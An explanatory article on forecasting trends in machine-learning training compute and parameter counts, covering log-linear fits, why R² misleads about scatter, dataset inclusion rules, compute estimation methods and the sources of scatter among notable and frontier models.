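# Scatter and separate eras in trend forecasts of machine-learning compute, parameters and performance

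## Fitting a trend line to compute and parameter data

To forecast a trend in artificial intelligence, forecasters plot some quantity for past models against the date on which each model appeared, fit a line through the points and extend it. The quantities with the longest records are training compute and parameters. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) in a model's final training run. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, which Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) calls "knobs". A model's size is its number of parameters. Forecasters extend trends in performance, meaning scores on tests, in much the same way.

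The data points scatter around the fitted lines. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the largest models of late 2015 used 100 to 1,000 times the compute that the trend at the time implied. The growth rate also seems to have changed, most clearly around 2010. Anyone who extends a line has to decide how much of this variation is noise around one trend and how much is a change in the trend.

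### The log-linear model

Parameter counts range from about ten in the 1950s to two trillion by 2022 (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*). On a linear axis, nearly every model before the last few years would appear near zero. A logarithmic axis gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from a thousand to ten thousand is as long as the step from a billion to ten billion. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM). A factor of two is about 0.3 OOM, because the base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301.

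The standard trend model is a straight line on that scale:

log10(y) = a + b·t + e

Here y is a model's training compute or parameter count, and t is its publication date in years. The constant a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope in OOM per year. The residual e is the model's log₁₀ y minus the line's value at its date. A model with a residual of +1 has a y ten times what the trend implies, and one with a residual of −0.3 has about half.

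A straight line fitted to the base-10 logarithm of y represents constant exponential growth, and its slope b gives the annual growth factor and the doubling time. Each year y grows by a factor of 10^b, and it doubles every 12 × 0.301 / b months, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. At 0.6 OOM a year, compute grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, each year and doubles every six months. Small differences in slope compound quickly, so two lines that start together and rise at 0.4 and 0.6 OOM a year are a factor of ten apart after five years.

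Published slopes often carry only one decimal, which is too coarse for the conversion, as the reported doubling times show.

| Data | Slope as printed (OOM/year) | Yearly factor from that slope | Doubling time from that slope | Doubling time reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 1952–2018 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 0.1 | 1.3 | 36 months | 39.1 months |
| Compute, 1952–2009 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 18 months | 21.3 months |
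| Compute, 2012–2022 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 months | 5.7 months |
| Parameters, 2018–2022 (Villalobos and colleagues) | 0.9 | 7.9 | 4.0 months | 4.2 months |

The mismatches between reported growth rates and doubling times come from rounding, and they are worst for slow trends. Rounding can also make two nearly identical results look different, so it is safer to compare the doubling times. For all models from 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues report growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year and a doubling time of 5.6 months. For 2012 to 2022, they report 0.6 OOM a year and 5.7 months.

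Nearly everyone chooses a and b by least squares, which takes the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Squaring stops positive and negative misses from cancelling, but it also makes large misses count for far more than small ones, so the logarithm has to come first. Suppose a curve gives half the true value for a model with a trillion parameters, and a billion parameters for an old model that had a million. On the raw scale, the first miss is 500 billion, with a square of 2.5 × 10^23, and the second is about a billion, with a square of about 10^18. The first therefore adds about 250,000 times as much to the sum, even though the second is wrong by a factor of a thousand and the first by a factor of only two. On the logarithmic scale the misses are 0.3 and 3, so the old model's error rightly counts about a hundred times as much as the new one's.

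Taking logarithms involves assuming that models deviate from the trend by ratios, and that a factor of two means the same in 1960 as in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues make a stronger assumption when they simulate parameter counts, because they draw the residuals from a normal distribution with the same variance for every date from the 1950s to 2022. Whether the variance is constant across periods has to be checked against the data.

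### A fit on the wrong scale

Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón encountered the raw-scale problem in 2021, when they published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, a post giving the parameter counts of 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. It included an interactive chart and a trend line for each domain, such as vision, language and games. The post is now on the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the most widely used database of AI models.

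A reader remarked that several of the lines, especially those for games and "other", did not look like the best fits and seemed to give great weight to the recent models with the most parameters. The reader guessed that the software was measuring its errors in parameters and not in logarithms of parameters. The authors agreed, and said that Altair, the Python charting library they had used to draw the lines, had fitted an exponential curve to the raw counts. Altair's documentation gives this curve as y = a·e^(bx) and lists ordinary least squares as the method for all its trends. The largest system in the collection was a Facebook recommender system with 12 trillion parameters, and in a raw-scale fit a few entries that large can outweigh decades of small ones.

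The post's graphs were redrawn, and its growth rates, which had been read off the charts by eye, were revised. The current version gives a doubling time of 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. For language models after that, it gives 4 to 8 months in two places and 3 to 5 months in another, which suggests how imprecise estimates by eye can be.

In this episode, only the definition of an error was wrong. The data were sound, the curve was correctly exponential, and the axis was logarithmic. This kind of mistake would also distort any study of scatter, because a curve fitted closely to the newest, largest models can miss the early ones by orders of magnitude and make the early decades look far noisier than they were.

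### The datasets and who gets into them

The founding dataset for compute, compiled by Sevilla and colleagues, covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to early 2022. Each system had to have a learning component, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance on the state of the art, or deployment in a notable context. Papers from 2020 onwards had had little time to collect citations, so Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgement for those. Only 19 of the systems in the fits date from before 2010, compared with 98 from 2010 on.

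Villalobos and colleagues compiled parameter counts for 238 models, using nearly the same tests of notability. They normally included only the largest model in each paper. Because 80% of the data points fall after 2010, they trust the data only for the last decade or so. Parameter counts are easier to recover than compute, because a reader can usually work them out from the description of the architecture even when a paper omits the total. But they are harder to compare across designs. A mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each input, can have an enormous number of parameters and use little compute on each.

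Epoch AI's 2024 update used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 98 from 2010 on in the 2022 paper. The database has since grown, and its rules have changed. Epoch AI's current documentation, *Inclusion*, lists 3,545 models of all kinds as of June 2026, of which 215 date from before 2010. The citation threshold for a notable model is now 5,000, although the summary on Epoch AI's data page still gives 1,000. A model can also qualify if it has more than a million monthly users, or if its training compute cost over $1 million in 2023 dollars or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater.

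A file downloaded today is therefore a different sample than the 2022 and 2024 files, even for the same years. The cost rule also admits models because of their compute, which is the quantity on the vertical axis, so the inclusion rules affect how widely the points spread.

### Estimating compute that nobody disclosed

Developers often do not publish their training compute, so many points on the charts are estimates. All of them cover only the final training run. Researchers usually train a model several times while settling its design, but papers seldom report those runs, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains.

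The preferred method is to count operations, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Processing one example (a forward pass) requires about two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about six operations per connection per example. For language models built on the transformer, now the dominant design, this gives the common shortcut of 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data, where each example is a token (a word or piece of a word).

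The shortcut overestimates the training compute of the original 2017 transformer by nearly 40%. Adding up the transformer's layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token in a forward pass. The model trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^9 tokens in all, so the total is 3 × 3.1 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9, or about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. With its 213 million parameters, the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Most of the excess comes from the word embeddings, look-up tables that hold parameters but perform no operations.

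Where the architecture is unclear, analysts estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the chips' running time by their peak speed and by a utilization rate, the share of that peak that the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model whose training took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilization, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 30% is an assumption. For the 2022 dataset, the compilers often assumed 10%, and often guessed the chip from the year of publication. Going from 10% to 30% triples an estimate, which moves the point up by almost half an order of magnitude.

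For the most secretive developers, a third method estimates compute from test scores. Analysts fit a curve of score against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would match the scores of the model whose compute is undisclosed. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how performance depends on compute, since they already assume a relationship between the two.

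Its documentation also grades each entry by the width of its 90% confidence interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is graded "speculative". Sevilla and colleagues were more optimistic in 2022, expecting most of their figures to be right within a factor of about two. They included that error in their confidence intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the line to 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two.

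### Which models the line runs through

A line fitted to all notable models tracks the typical notable model, so it seldom suits forecasts of the largest systems. An alternative is to fit only record-setters, models that used more compute than every model before them. But one unusually large early model can hold the record for years, which excludes every later model that used less compute. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Alex Lyzhov, in which GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. They caution against fitting lines to record-setters for this reason, though they do it themselves as a check.

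Another option is the running top ten. In 2024, Epoch AI adopted it to define frontier models as those that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. A single outlier cannot keep other models off this list. The choice of ten hardly matters, since cut-offs from 5 to 20 gave growth of between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

The 2022 paper instead used a Z-score to filter and classify models. For each model, it took the logarithm of compute, subtracted the average for models published around the same time, and divided by that group's standard deviation. The description of the method gives the window as 1.5 years on either side, but the table of definitions gives two years. The paper excluded five of the 123 models because their Z-scores were below −2, many of them from novel domains such as poker. It labelled models from 2016 onwards "large-scale" if their Z-score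 was 0.76 or above and "regular-scale" otherwise.

The threshold of 0.76 has no theoretical basis. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, then looked for a threshold that reproduced their choice. Lowering it to 0.6 and 0.54 enlarged the group from 20 models to 26 and 32, and lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 months to 10.7 and 11.6, so the slope depends little on the exact threshold. It is less certain that these models form a separate group. The rule classed 19 of the 79 models from 2016 to 2022 as large-scale, or 24%, and a single normally distributed population would yield a similar share, because about 22% of its values would lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean.

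Epoch AI has since dropped the Z-score rule. On its 2024 data, the rule would have put growth since 2010 at 3.7 times a year, compared with 5.3 for the running top ten and 4.1 for all notable models. Epoch AI still uses the term "large-scale", but in its *Data on AI Models* (2025) the term covers any model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, regardless of its date.

Even after the sample is chosen, the same data points can be fitted with different trend lines. Sevilla and colleagues describe two interpretations of the years after 2012. In one, training compute follows a single trend, doubling every four months until the end of 2017 and every five months after that. In the other, regular-scale models kept a steady pace throughout, while a separate large-scale trend split off above them in late 2015. The researchers preferred the second and divided the history since 1952 into three eras, but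 conceded that they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models. Extra lines never make a least-squares fit worse, so a closer fit doesn't show which interpretation is right.

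## How large the scatter is in each period

Papers on these trends usually report the quality of a fit as R², the share of the variance in the logged values that the line accounts for. R² depends on how steep the line is and how many years it covers, as well as on the scatter, so you can't tell much from it about whether one era was noisier than another. Comparing eras requires the residual standard deviation, σ, which is the typical distance between a model and its line in orders of magnitude (OOM).

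### R² and residual variance

The residuals around a least-squares line average zero and have no correlation with the date. The variance of the logged values therefore splits into two terms that add up exactly:

Var(log10 y) = b²·Var(t) + σ²

Here b is the slope and Var(t) is the variance of the publication dates. The term b²·Var(t) is the variance that comes from the line's own rise, and σ² is the residual variance. R² is the share of the total that comes from the rise:

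R² = b²·Var(t) / (b²·Var(t) + σ²)

A longer window raises Var(t), a steeper line raises b², and either change raises R² even if the models lie no closer to the line. If the dates fall evenly over a window of L years, Var(t) is L²/12. Suppose compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year and the scatter σ is 1.2 OOM regardless of window or growth rate, a typical miss by a factor of 16. R² is then 0.75 over 12 years of data, 0.43 over six years and 0.16 over three. If growth were only 0.2 OOM a year, R² over 12 years would be 0.25.

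Sevilla and colleagues fit the deep learning era twice, starting in 2010 and in 2012, and seven models fall between the two dates. Adding those seven to the later era makes it two years longer and raises its R² from 0.58 to 0.70, with almost no change in slope. Adding them to the earlier era instead makes its line steeper and also raises its R², from 0.77 to 0.83.

### The published values

For training compute, R² falls from one period to the next. Sevilla and colleagues report 0.77 for 1952–2009, 0.55 for 2010–2016 and 0.33 for all models from 2016 to 2022. Parameter counts show the same pattern: Villalobos and colleagues report 0.62 for 1952–2018 and 0.31 for 2018–2022. The decline does not by itself show that models have become more erratic, because R² also depends on how much the trend rises over the period, and the early periods are 57 and 66 years long while the later ones are only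 four to six.

Both papers also divide their latest period by size. Among models from 2016 to 2022, R² is 0.48 for the 60 regular-scale models and 0.66 for the 19 large-scale ones. In the parameter counts after 2018, R² is 0.25 for the 102 models below 20 billion parameters and 0.00 for the 27 above 70 billion, with almost no models in between.

### From R² to scatter

Rearranging the formula gives σ:

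σ = |b| · SD(t) · √((1 − R²) / R²)

SD(t) is the standard deviation of the dates. The papers' tables do not include σ, so the values below are estimates based on the published R², doubling times and periods. The slopes are calculated from the doubling times to avoid the rounding in the printed slopes. The estimates assume that dates are spread evenly across each period, so SD(t) is the period's length divided by √12. For compute in 2010–2016, the slope is 0.68 OOM a year, SD(t) is 1.73 years and the square root is 0.90, so σ is 1.07 OOM.

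| Data | Models | Window (years) | Slope (OOM/year) | Published R² | Estimated σ (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 1952–2009 | 19 | 57 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 1.53 |
| Compute, 2010–2016 | 20 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| Compute, 2016–2022, all | 79 | 6.1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Compute, 2016–2022, regular-scale | 60 | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 1.12 |
| Compute, 2016–2022, large-scale | 19 | 6.1 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
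| Parameters, 1952–2018 | 109 | 66 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| Parameters, 2018–2022, all | 129 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 1.48 |
| Parameters, 2018–2022, below 20 billion | 102 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Parameters, 2018–2022, above 70 billion | 27 | 4 | about 0 | 0.00 | at most 0.73 |

The second decimal is there so that readers can check the sums, and the data do not support that much precision.

For compute, the era with the highest R² also has the widest scatter. A typical model from 1952–2009 lies a factor of about 33 above or below its era's trend line, compared with 12 for 2010–2016 and 23 for 2016–2022. The early line still accounts for 77% of the variance because compute rose by nearly ten orders of magnitude over those decades, and a factor of 33 is small by comparison.

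### How firm the compute figures are

The assumption of even dates matters most for the longest windows, since σ is proportional to SD(t). If the dates of the 19 early models were a fifth less spread out than assumed, σ would be 1.2 OOM instead of 1.5. For σ to be as low as the 1.07 of 2010–2016, all 19 dates would have to be spread evenly over about 40 years. That seems unlikely, because the early systems that the paper cites include a cluster from around 1960, such as Rosenblatt's perceptron and Samuel's checkers program, and then little until the neocognitron of 1980. That gap widens the spread, so the true σ may well be higher than 1.5.

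The models from 2010 to 2022 aren't evenly spread over time either, because about four-fifths of the 98 appeared after the start of 2016. Assuming an even spread gives a σ of 1.5 for 2010–2022, which is larger than the σ of either half, although the two halves have similar slopes. Correcting for the crowding after 2016 lowers it to about 1.25. The same correction gives about 1.3 for 2012–2022, so dropping the seven models from 2010 and 2011 hardly changes the scatter, even though R² falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

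Small samples are a bigger problem. With about 20 models, an estimate of σ has a standard error of roughly a sixth of its value, even if the dates are known exactly. The estimates are then 1.5 ± 0.25 for the early era and 1.1 ± 0.2 for 2010–2016, and chance alone could produce that difference. The difference between 2010–2016 and 2016–2022 is even smaller.

The scatter in each period also depends on where one period ends and the next begins. Sevilla and colleagues also fit the same data with the division at the end of 2017, when DeepMind released its game-playing system AlphaZero. R² is 0.48 for the 31 models from September 2012 to that point and 0.36 for the 62 models after it. Converted in the same way, these give a σ of about 1.5 OOM before the division and 1.3 after it, so the earlier period is noisier, whereas the later one is noisier when the division is at 2016. The models of 2016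 and 2017, which include the very large AlphaGo systems, increase the scatter of whichever period includes them. The safest reading is that compute scatter among notable models has stayed between 1 and 1.5 OOM since 1952, with no clear trend.

All of these values are slightly too low for the full dataset because they exclude the five low-compute outliers that Sevilla and colleagues removed. Including those five would widen the overall scatter by about 6% or more.

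### Why splitting by size narrows the scatter

The estimated scatter for 2016–2022 falls from 1.35 OOM for all models to 1.12 for the regular-scale models and 0.43 for the large-scale ones. Splitting any set of points into a higher and a lower group leaves less scatter in each, so this drop doesn't by itself show that there are two separate populations, each with its own tighter trend. Cutting a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.35 at the large-scale threshold, 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, leaves a standard deviation of 1.0 in the lower part and 0.65 in the upper part.

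The scatter of the regular-scale models is therefore no smaller than the cut alone would make it. The large-scale models have somewhat less scatter, at 0.43, but there are only 19 of them, and they were originally picked out by eye. Their R² is 0.66, twice the figure for all models. The higher R² here comes from smaller residuals rather than a steeper line or a longer window, since their slope is the flattest of the three and the window is the same. However, much of the reduction in residuals follows from how the group was selected.

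### Parameter counts

In the parameter data, R² is most clearly misleading for the 27 models above 70 billion parameters. Their R² is 0.00, the lowest value in either paper, yet they are probably the most tightly grouped set in the parameter data. Villalobos and colleagues give their range as 70 billion to 2 trillion parameters, or about 1.5 OOM. A standard deviation can never exceed half the range, so σ is at most 0.73 OOM, and it would be about 0.4 OOM if the models were evenly spread over that range. R² is zero because the trend line is flat, so the scatter makes up all of the variance, however small it is. The conversion formula doesn't work here because it multiplies a slope of zero by an infinite ratio, so the range has to be used instead.

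The cluster's range may be wider than stated. If the cluster includes the 12-trillion-parameter recommender system from the 2021 collection, its range is 2.2 orders of magnitude and σ is at most 1.1, still below the 1.5 for all models after 2018.

Leaving out this cluster lowers both R² and the scatter. For models below 20 billion parameters, R² is 0.25, compared with 0.31 for all models after 2018. Their σ is 0.9 OOM instead of 1.5, so a typical miss shrinks from a factor of 30 to a factor of 8. R² still falls because the slope drops by almost half, which lowers R² more than the smaller residuals raise it. The caution about selecting models by size applies here too.

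The published summary figures are about equally consistent with a large increase in parameter scatter around 2018 and with almost none. The figure of about 1.5 OOM for 2018–2022 is fairly stable. Using the doubling time of 4.0 months from the web summary by Villalobos and colleagues, instead of the paper's 4.2, would only raise σ from 1.48 to 1.56. The 1.38 for 1952–2018 is much less certain, because over half of those 109 models date from 2010 or later. σ is about 1.4 if the older ones are spread evenly between 1952 and 2010, but closer to 0.8 if nearly all of them date from 1980 onwards.

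### Notable models and frontier models

Forecasts often concern only the largest models, which follow their trend much more closely than notable models in general. Epoch AI's 2024 update compares the two groups by the average squared error of a single straight line under ten-fold cross-validation, so no conversion from R² is needed. Analysts divide the models into ten parts, fit the line to nine, measure the squared errors on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested every part. The result is close to the residual variance, but usually a few percent higher because each error is measured on a model left out of the fit.

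| Models | Average squared error | Bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 3.27 | 2.85–3.66 |
| Running top ten by compute | 0.74 | 0.47–0.97 |
| Running top ten, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 0.53 | 0.38–0.67 |
| Notable language models, June 2017 to May 2024 | 2.96 | 2.45–3.47 |
| Running top ten language models | 0.51 | 0.34–0.65 |

(The article's tables label these as 90% intervals, while its text describes them as 80%.)

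The squared error for all notable models is 4.4 times that for the top ten, so the typical error on the logarithmic scale is about twice as large. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the ratio rises to 6.2 and the typical error is 2.5 times as large. The ratio for language models is similar, at 5.8. The intervals for the broad groups and the top-ten groups are far apart, so this difference is much better established than any difference between eras.

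These errors are harder to express in orders of magnitude (OOM), because the article does not state the base of its logarithms. If the base is 10, the typical miss is 1.8 OOM for notable models and 0.86 for the top ten. If the logarithms are natural, the figures are 0.79 and 0.37. The published interval around the notable models' growth rate suggests base 10. The uncertainty of a slope depends on the scatter, the number of models and the spread of their dates. With 333 models, base 10 would imply that the dates have a standard deviation of about 3.3 years, and natural logarithms would imply 1.4. The sample covers more than 14 years, so 3.3 is much more plausible. This inference is indirect, so the ratios are safer to use, since they hold for any base.

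Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, cuts the average squared error for the top ten frontier models by more than a quarter. In the 2022 data, Sevilla and colleagues found that removing the same two systems raised R² for record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 from 0.66 to 0.93. The slopes were similar, so most of that rise reflects smaller residuals, with σ falling from about 0.5 to 0.2 OOM.

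The frontier's scatter is small partly because of how the frontier is defined. A model trained with very little compute can still be notable and add a large negative residual to the broad group, but it cannot enter the top ten. The strictness of the cutoff could therefore affect the result, and Epoch AI's documentation gives the cutoff as the top ten, while its downloads page gives the top five. Anyone repeating the comparison with a newly downloaded file would need to check which rule selected its frontier models.

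## Why the scatter differs between periods

The scatter in compute among notable models has stayed between about 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) since 1952, but its causes have changed. Go-playing systems that cost millions of dollars entered the data after 2015, and academic models have since almost disappeared from it. Some causes widen the scatter and others narrow it, so changes in them can offset each other.

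The causes are easiest to compare by variance, because variances, unlike standard deviations, add up when the causes are independent. For 2016–2022, the estimated scatter of 1.35 OOM corresponds to a variance of 1.82, and most of the sizes below are shares of that variance.

### Two groups around one line

When a sample mixes groups with different averages, its total variance is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between the group means. For two groups this is

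σ² = p·σ₁² + (1 − p)·σ₂² + p(1 − p)·d²

where p is the upper group's share of the models, σ₁ and σ₂ are the scatter within the upper and lower groups, and d is the distance between their averages in OOM.

Sevilla and colleagues place the large-scale models of 2016–2022 about two OOM above the rest. These models make up 24% of the sample, so the last term is 0.24 × 0.76 × 2² = 0.73, or 40% of the total variance. The scatter within the groups adds 1.0, which brings the sum to 1.73. This is close to the total of 1.82, given how roughly each part is known.

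The result depends heavily on the gap, because the gap is squared. The paper's abstract describes large-scale models as needing 10 to 100 times more compute, while its conclusion says they start two to three OOM above the earlier trend. A gap of one OOM would contribute only 0.18, but a gap of three would contribute 1.64 and push the total above the variance in the data. The two fitted lines are about 3.1 OOM apart in 2016 and 1.5 apart in 2022, so two is a reasonable middle value, if slightly low.

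The large-scale models first appeared in late 2015, so they add almost nothing to the variance of 2010–2016. The estimated variance rises by 0.68 in the next period, from 1.14 to 1.82. The large-scale models alone would account for the whole rise, and the remaining models would be about as scattered as before.

All of this assumes that the two groups are real. Cutting a single normal distribution at the large-scale threshold would also produce two parts, with averages 2.3 orders of magnitude apart, and under the formula, that gap would account for half of the variance.

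### Domains

Vision, language and games systems have their own compute trends, and a single line through all of them turns the differences into scatter. Sevilla and colleagues fitted each domain separately for 2009–2022:

| Domain | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | Trend line in 2022 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 | 5.1 to 7.4 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 2 × 10^23 |
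| Games | 13 | 4.5 | −4.1 to 35.5 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 | 5.8 to 8.2 | 7 × 10^21 |

Games systems have no stable trend. The interval for the slope runs from 0.0 to 1.1 OOM a year, or from no growth to more than tenfold growth each year. The interval for the doubling time includes negative values because some of the random resamples gave a falling line. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that there may be too little data, that different games may be different domains, or that researchers never pushed forward in games as systematically as elsewhere. The games group also combines very large corporate projects with much smaller ones.

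By 2022, the language and games lines are about 1.5 OOM above the other two. Just over half of the models fall in the upper pair, so the domain gap adds about 0.53 × 0.47 × 1.5² = 0.56 to the variance at that date, or about 30% of 1.82. The gap was smaller earlier because language compute grew faster than vision compute. Extending both lines back at their own rates puts them only 0.6 OOM apart in 2016. A growing gap between domains widens the scatter around a common line even if every domain follows its own trend as closely as before.

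This 30% can't be added to the 40% for large-scale models because the two overlap. Many of the large-scale models played games or processed language, so adding the percentages would count their high compute twice, once under size and once under domain.

A system's domain affects its parameter count differently from its training compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero had fewer parameters than AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that many people credit with starting the deep learning era, but used almost five orders of magnitude more compute in training. Much of that compute went into games AlphaZero played against itself, which took about 800 passes through the network per move. A system like this lies far above the compute trend and below the parameter trend.

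A reader of the 2021 parameter post suggested that the field's biggest experiments moved from vision to games around 2015 and then to language around 2019. Games need few parameters for their compute, so the largest model sizes would have stalled during the games years and then jumped, even if compute had grown smoothly. If he is right, part of the apparent break in parameters around 2018 comes from a change in what people were building.

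### Total and active parameters

Architecture affects parameter counts far more than it affects compute, because some designs have many parameters that require little computation. Word embeddings, for example, make up 29% of the original transformer's parameters. The parameter counts of older language systems depended even more on vocabulary. Epoch AI names the Hiero translation system of 2005 and Word2Vec of 2013 as models whose size grew with the number of words they covered, and this kept language models larger than models in other domains long before the recent boom.

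Mixture-of-experts models create a larger gap because each token passes through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Total parameters are all the numbers learned in training, while active parameters are those used to process one token. If a model has one trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones, the ratio is 20, so its position on a parameter chart shifts by 1.3 orders of magnitude depending on which count the chart uses.

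The effect on scatter follows from the formula for two groups. If one model in ten were that sparse and the rest were dense (with all parameters active), counting total parameters would add 0.15 to the variance. If half were that sparse, it would add 0.42, about a fifth of the estimated parameter variance for 2018–2022. The contribution shrinks as the sparse share rises above half. Once every model is that sparse, this source adds no scatter, but the whole trend has moved up by 1.3 OOM, which would look like a jump on a chart.

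Compute depends on the number of active parameters, so Epoch AI counts only the active experts when it estimates operations. Using total parameters in the usual shortcut would overestimate the training compute of the trillion-parameter example 20-fold.

### Unequal budgets

University researchers can afford only a tiny fraction of the compute that large companies use. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train most models) at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running for three months at 30% utilization would perform about 9 × 10^21 FLOP if each were as fast as Nvidia's H800, a data-centre chip with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. The largest 2024 training run in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) is OpenAI's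 GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 4,000 times as much.

Very little of this 3.6 OOM gap appears in the recent data. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. For 2025, the United Nations University puts industry's share at over 90%. When small academic projects no longer qualify as notable, the recorded scatter can shrink even as the real inequality grows.

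The reverse happened around 2016, when companies began spending far more on a few projects than the trend implied. Sevilla and colleagues cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. They treat these figures as rough and say they can't tell without inside knowledge whether such projects continued a trend or were different in kind.

Compute spending also differs widely between companies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, which spent $216 million and $141 million over later twelve-month periods. Final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending (roughly $480 million), 12.3% of Z.ai's (roughly $27 million) and 22.6% of MiniMax's (roughly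 $32 million). OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax in total but only about 15 times as much on final runs, so total budgets overstate the gap in compute between their models. These figures are in dollars and cover all the models each company released, so they are only a loose guide to any single point on a compute chart.

The differences are much smaller among the richest developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Anthropic probably had over a million and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. These tentative estimates are within a factor of three, or less than half an OOM. If the frontier consists of companies with such similar resources, its small scatter is unsurprising.

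Companies can still choose to depart from the trend. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest industrial machines of 2019 to 2025 consistently had about ten times the computing performance the largest training runs needed. A company with one of these machines had enough hardware to train a model well above the trend line, although it would have had to take the machine away from experiments and other work.

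#### How compute divides among models

Kumar and Manning examine how the training compute of each year's notable models was divided between large and small ones. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra. Models within one OOM of it took 90% of the compute, those one to two OOM below it took 8.6%, and those two to three OOM below took 1%. The other years from 2017 show a similar pattern, which they write as

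A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of the year's largest, and A(m) is the share of all compute that went to models of that size or smaller. The exponent k was between about 0.9 and 1.1 every year.

With k = 1, each OOM receives a tenth of the compute of the one above, but a model there also needs only a tenth as much, so every OOM contains about the same number of models. The counts for 2023 fit this well, with 5 models within half an OOM of the frontier, 6 in the next half and 6 in the half below that. The counts for 2021 were less even, at 4, 15 and 8.

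A flat distribution has a standard deviation equal to its width divided by √12, so the scatter is 1.15 OOM if models are spread evenly over the four OOM below the frontier, and 1.44 OOM if they are spread over five. Those values span most of the range estimated for notable models since 1952. If this explanation is right, the scatter mainly reflects how far below the frontier a model can fall and still enter the dataset. The match is weak evidence at best, since Kumar and Manning found no standard distribution that clearly fits the historical data.

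Their figures also show that the largest model's share of compute varies from year to year. GPT-3 used 46% of the compute in the 2020 sample, while Google's Minerva, the largest model of 2022, used 15%. With k = 1, a smaller share for the largest model means more models in every order of magnitude below it, but the same spread. Years with one dominant model therefore have fewer points, so their scatter is harder to estimate but no larger.

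### Estimation error

Sevilla and colleagues allowed for a factor-of-two error, uniformly distributed over a range of 0.60 OOM. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.60/√12, or 0.17 OOM. Its variance is 0.03, less than 2% of the total variance for 2016–2022, so perfect measurements would have lowered the scatter only from 1.35 to 1.34 OOM.

An error of this size matters more for tightly grouped models. Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the record-setting models of 2016–2022 have a scatter of only about 0.2 OOM, and the error could account for more than half of their variance.

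A factor of two is also too optimistic for many models released since 2023. Epoch AI's confidence grades can be converted into variances if the errors are normal on the logarithmic scale, since a 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations either way:

| Grade | 90% interval, either way | Standard deviation (OOM) | Variance | Share of 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 5% |
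| Likely | factor of 10 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 45% |

(The grades have changed over time. Epoch AI's *Changelog* includes an update that redefined them as 90% intervals, so an old download may use them differently.)

If every frontier entry were speculative, error alone would produce a variance of 0.82. Assuming base-10 logarithms, this is more than the total variance of 0.74 that Epoch AI measured for the top ten between 2010 and May 2024.

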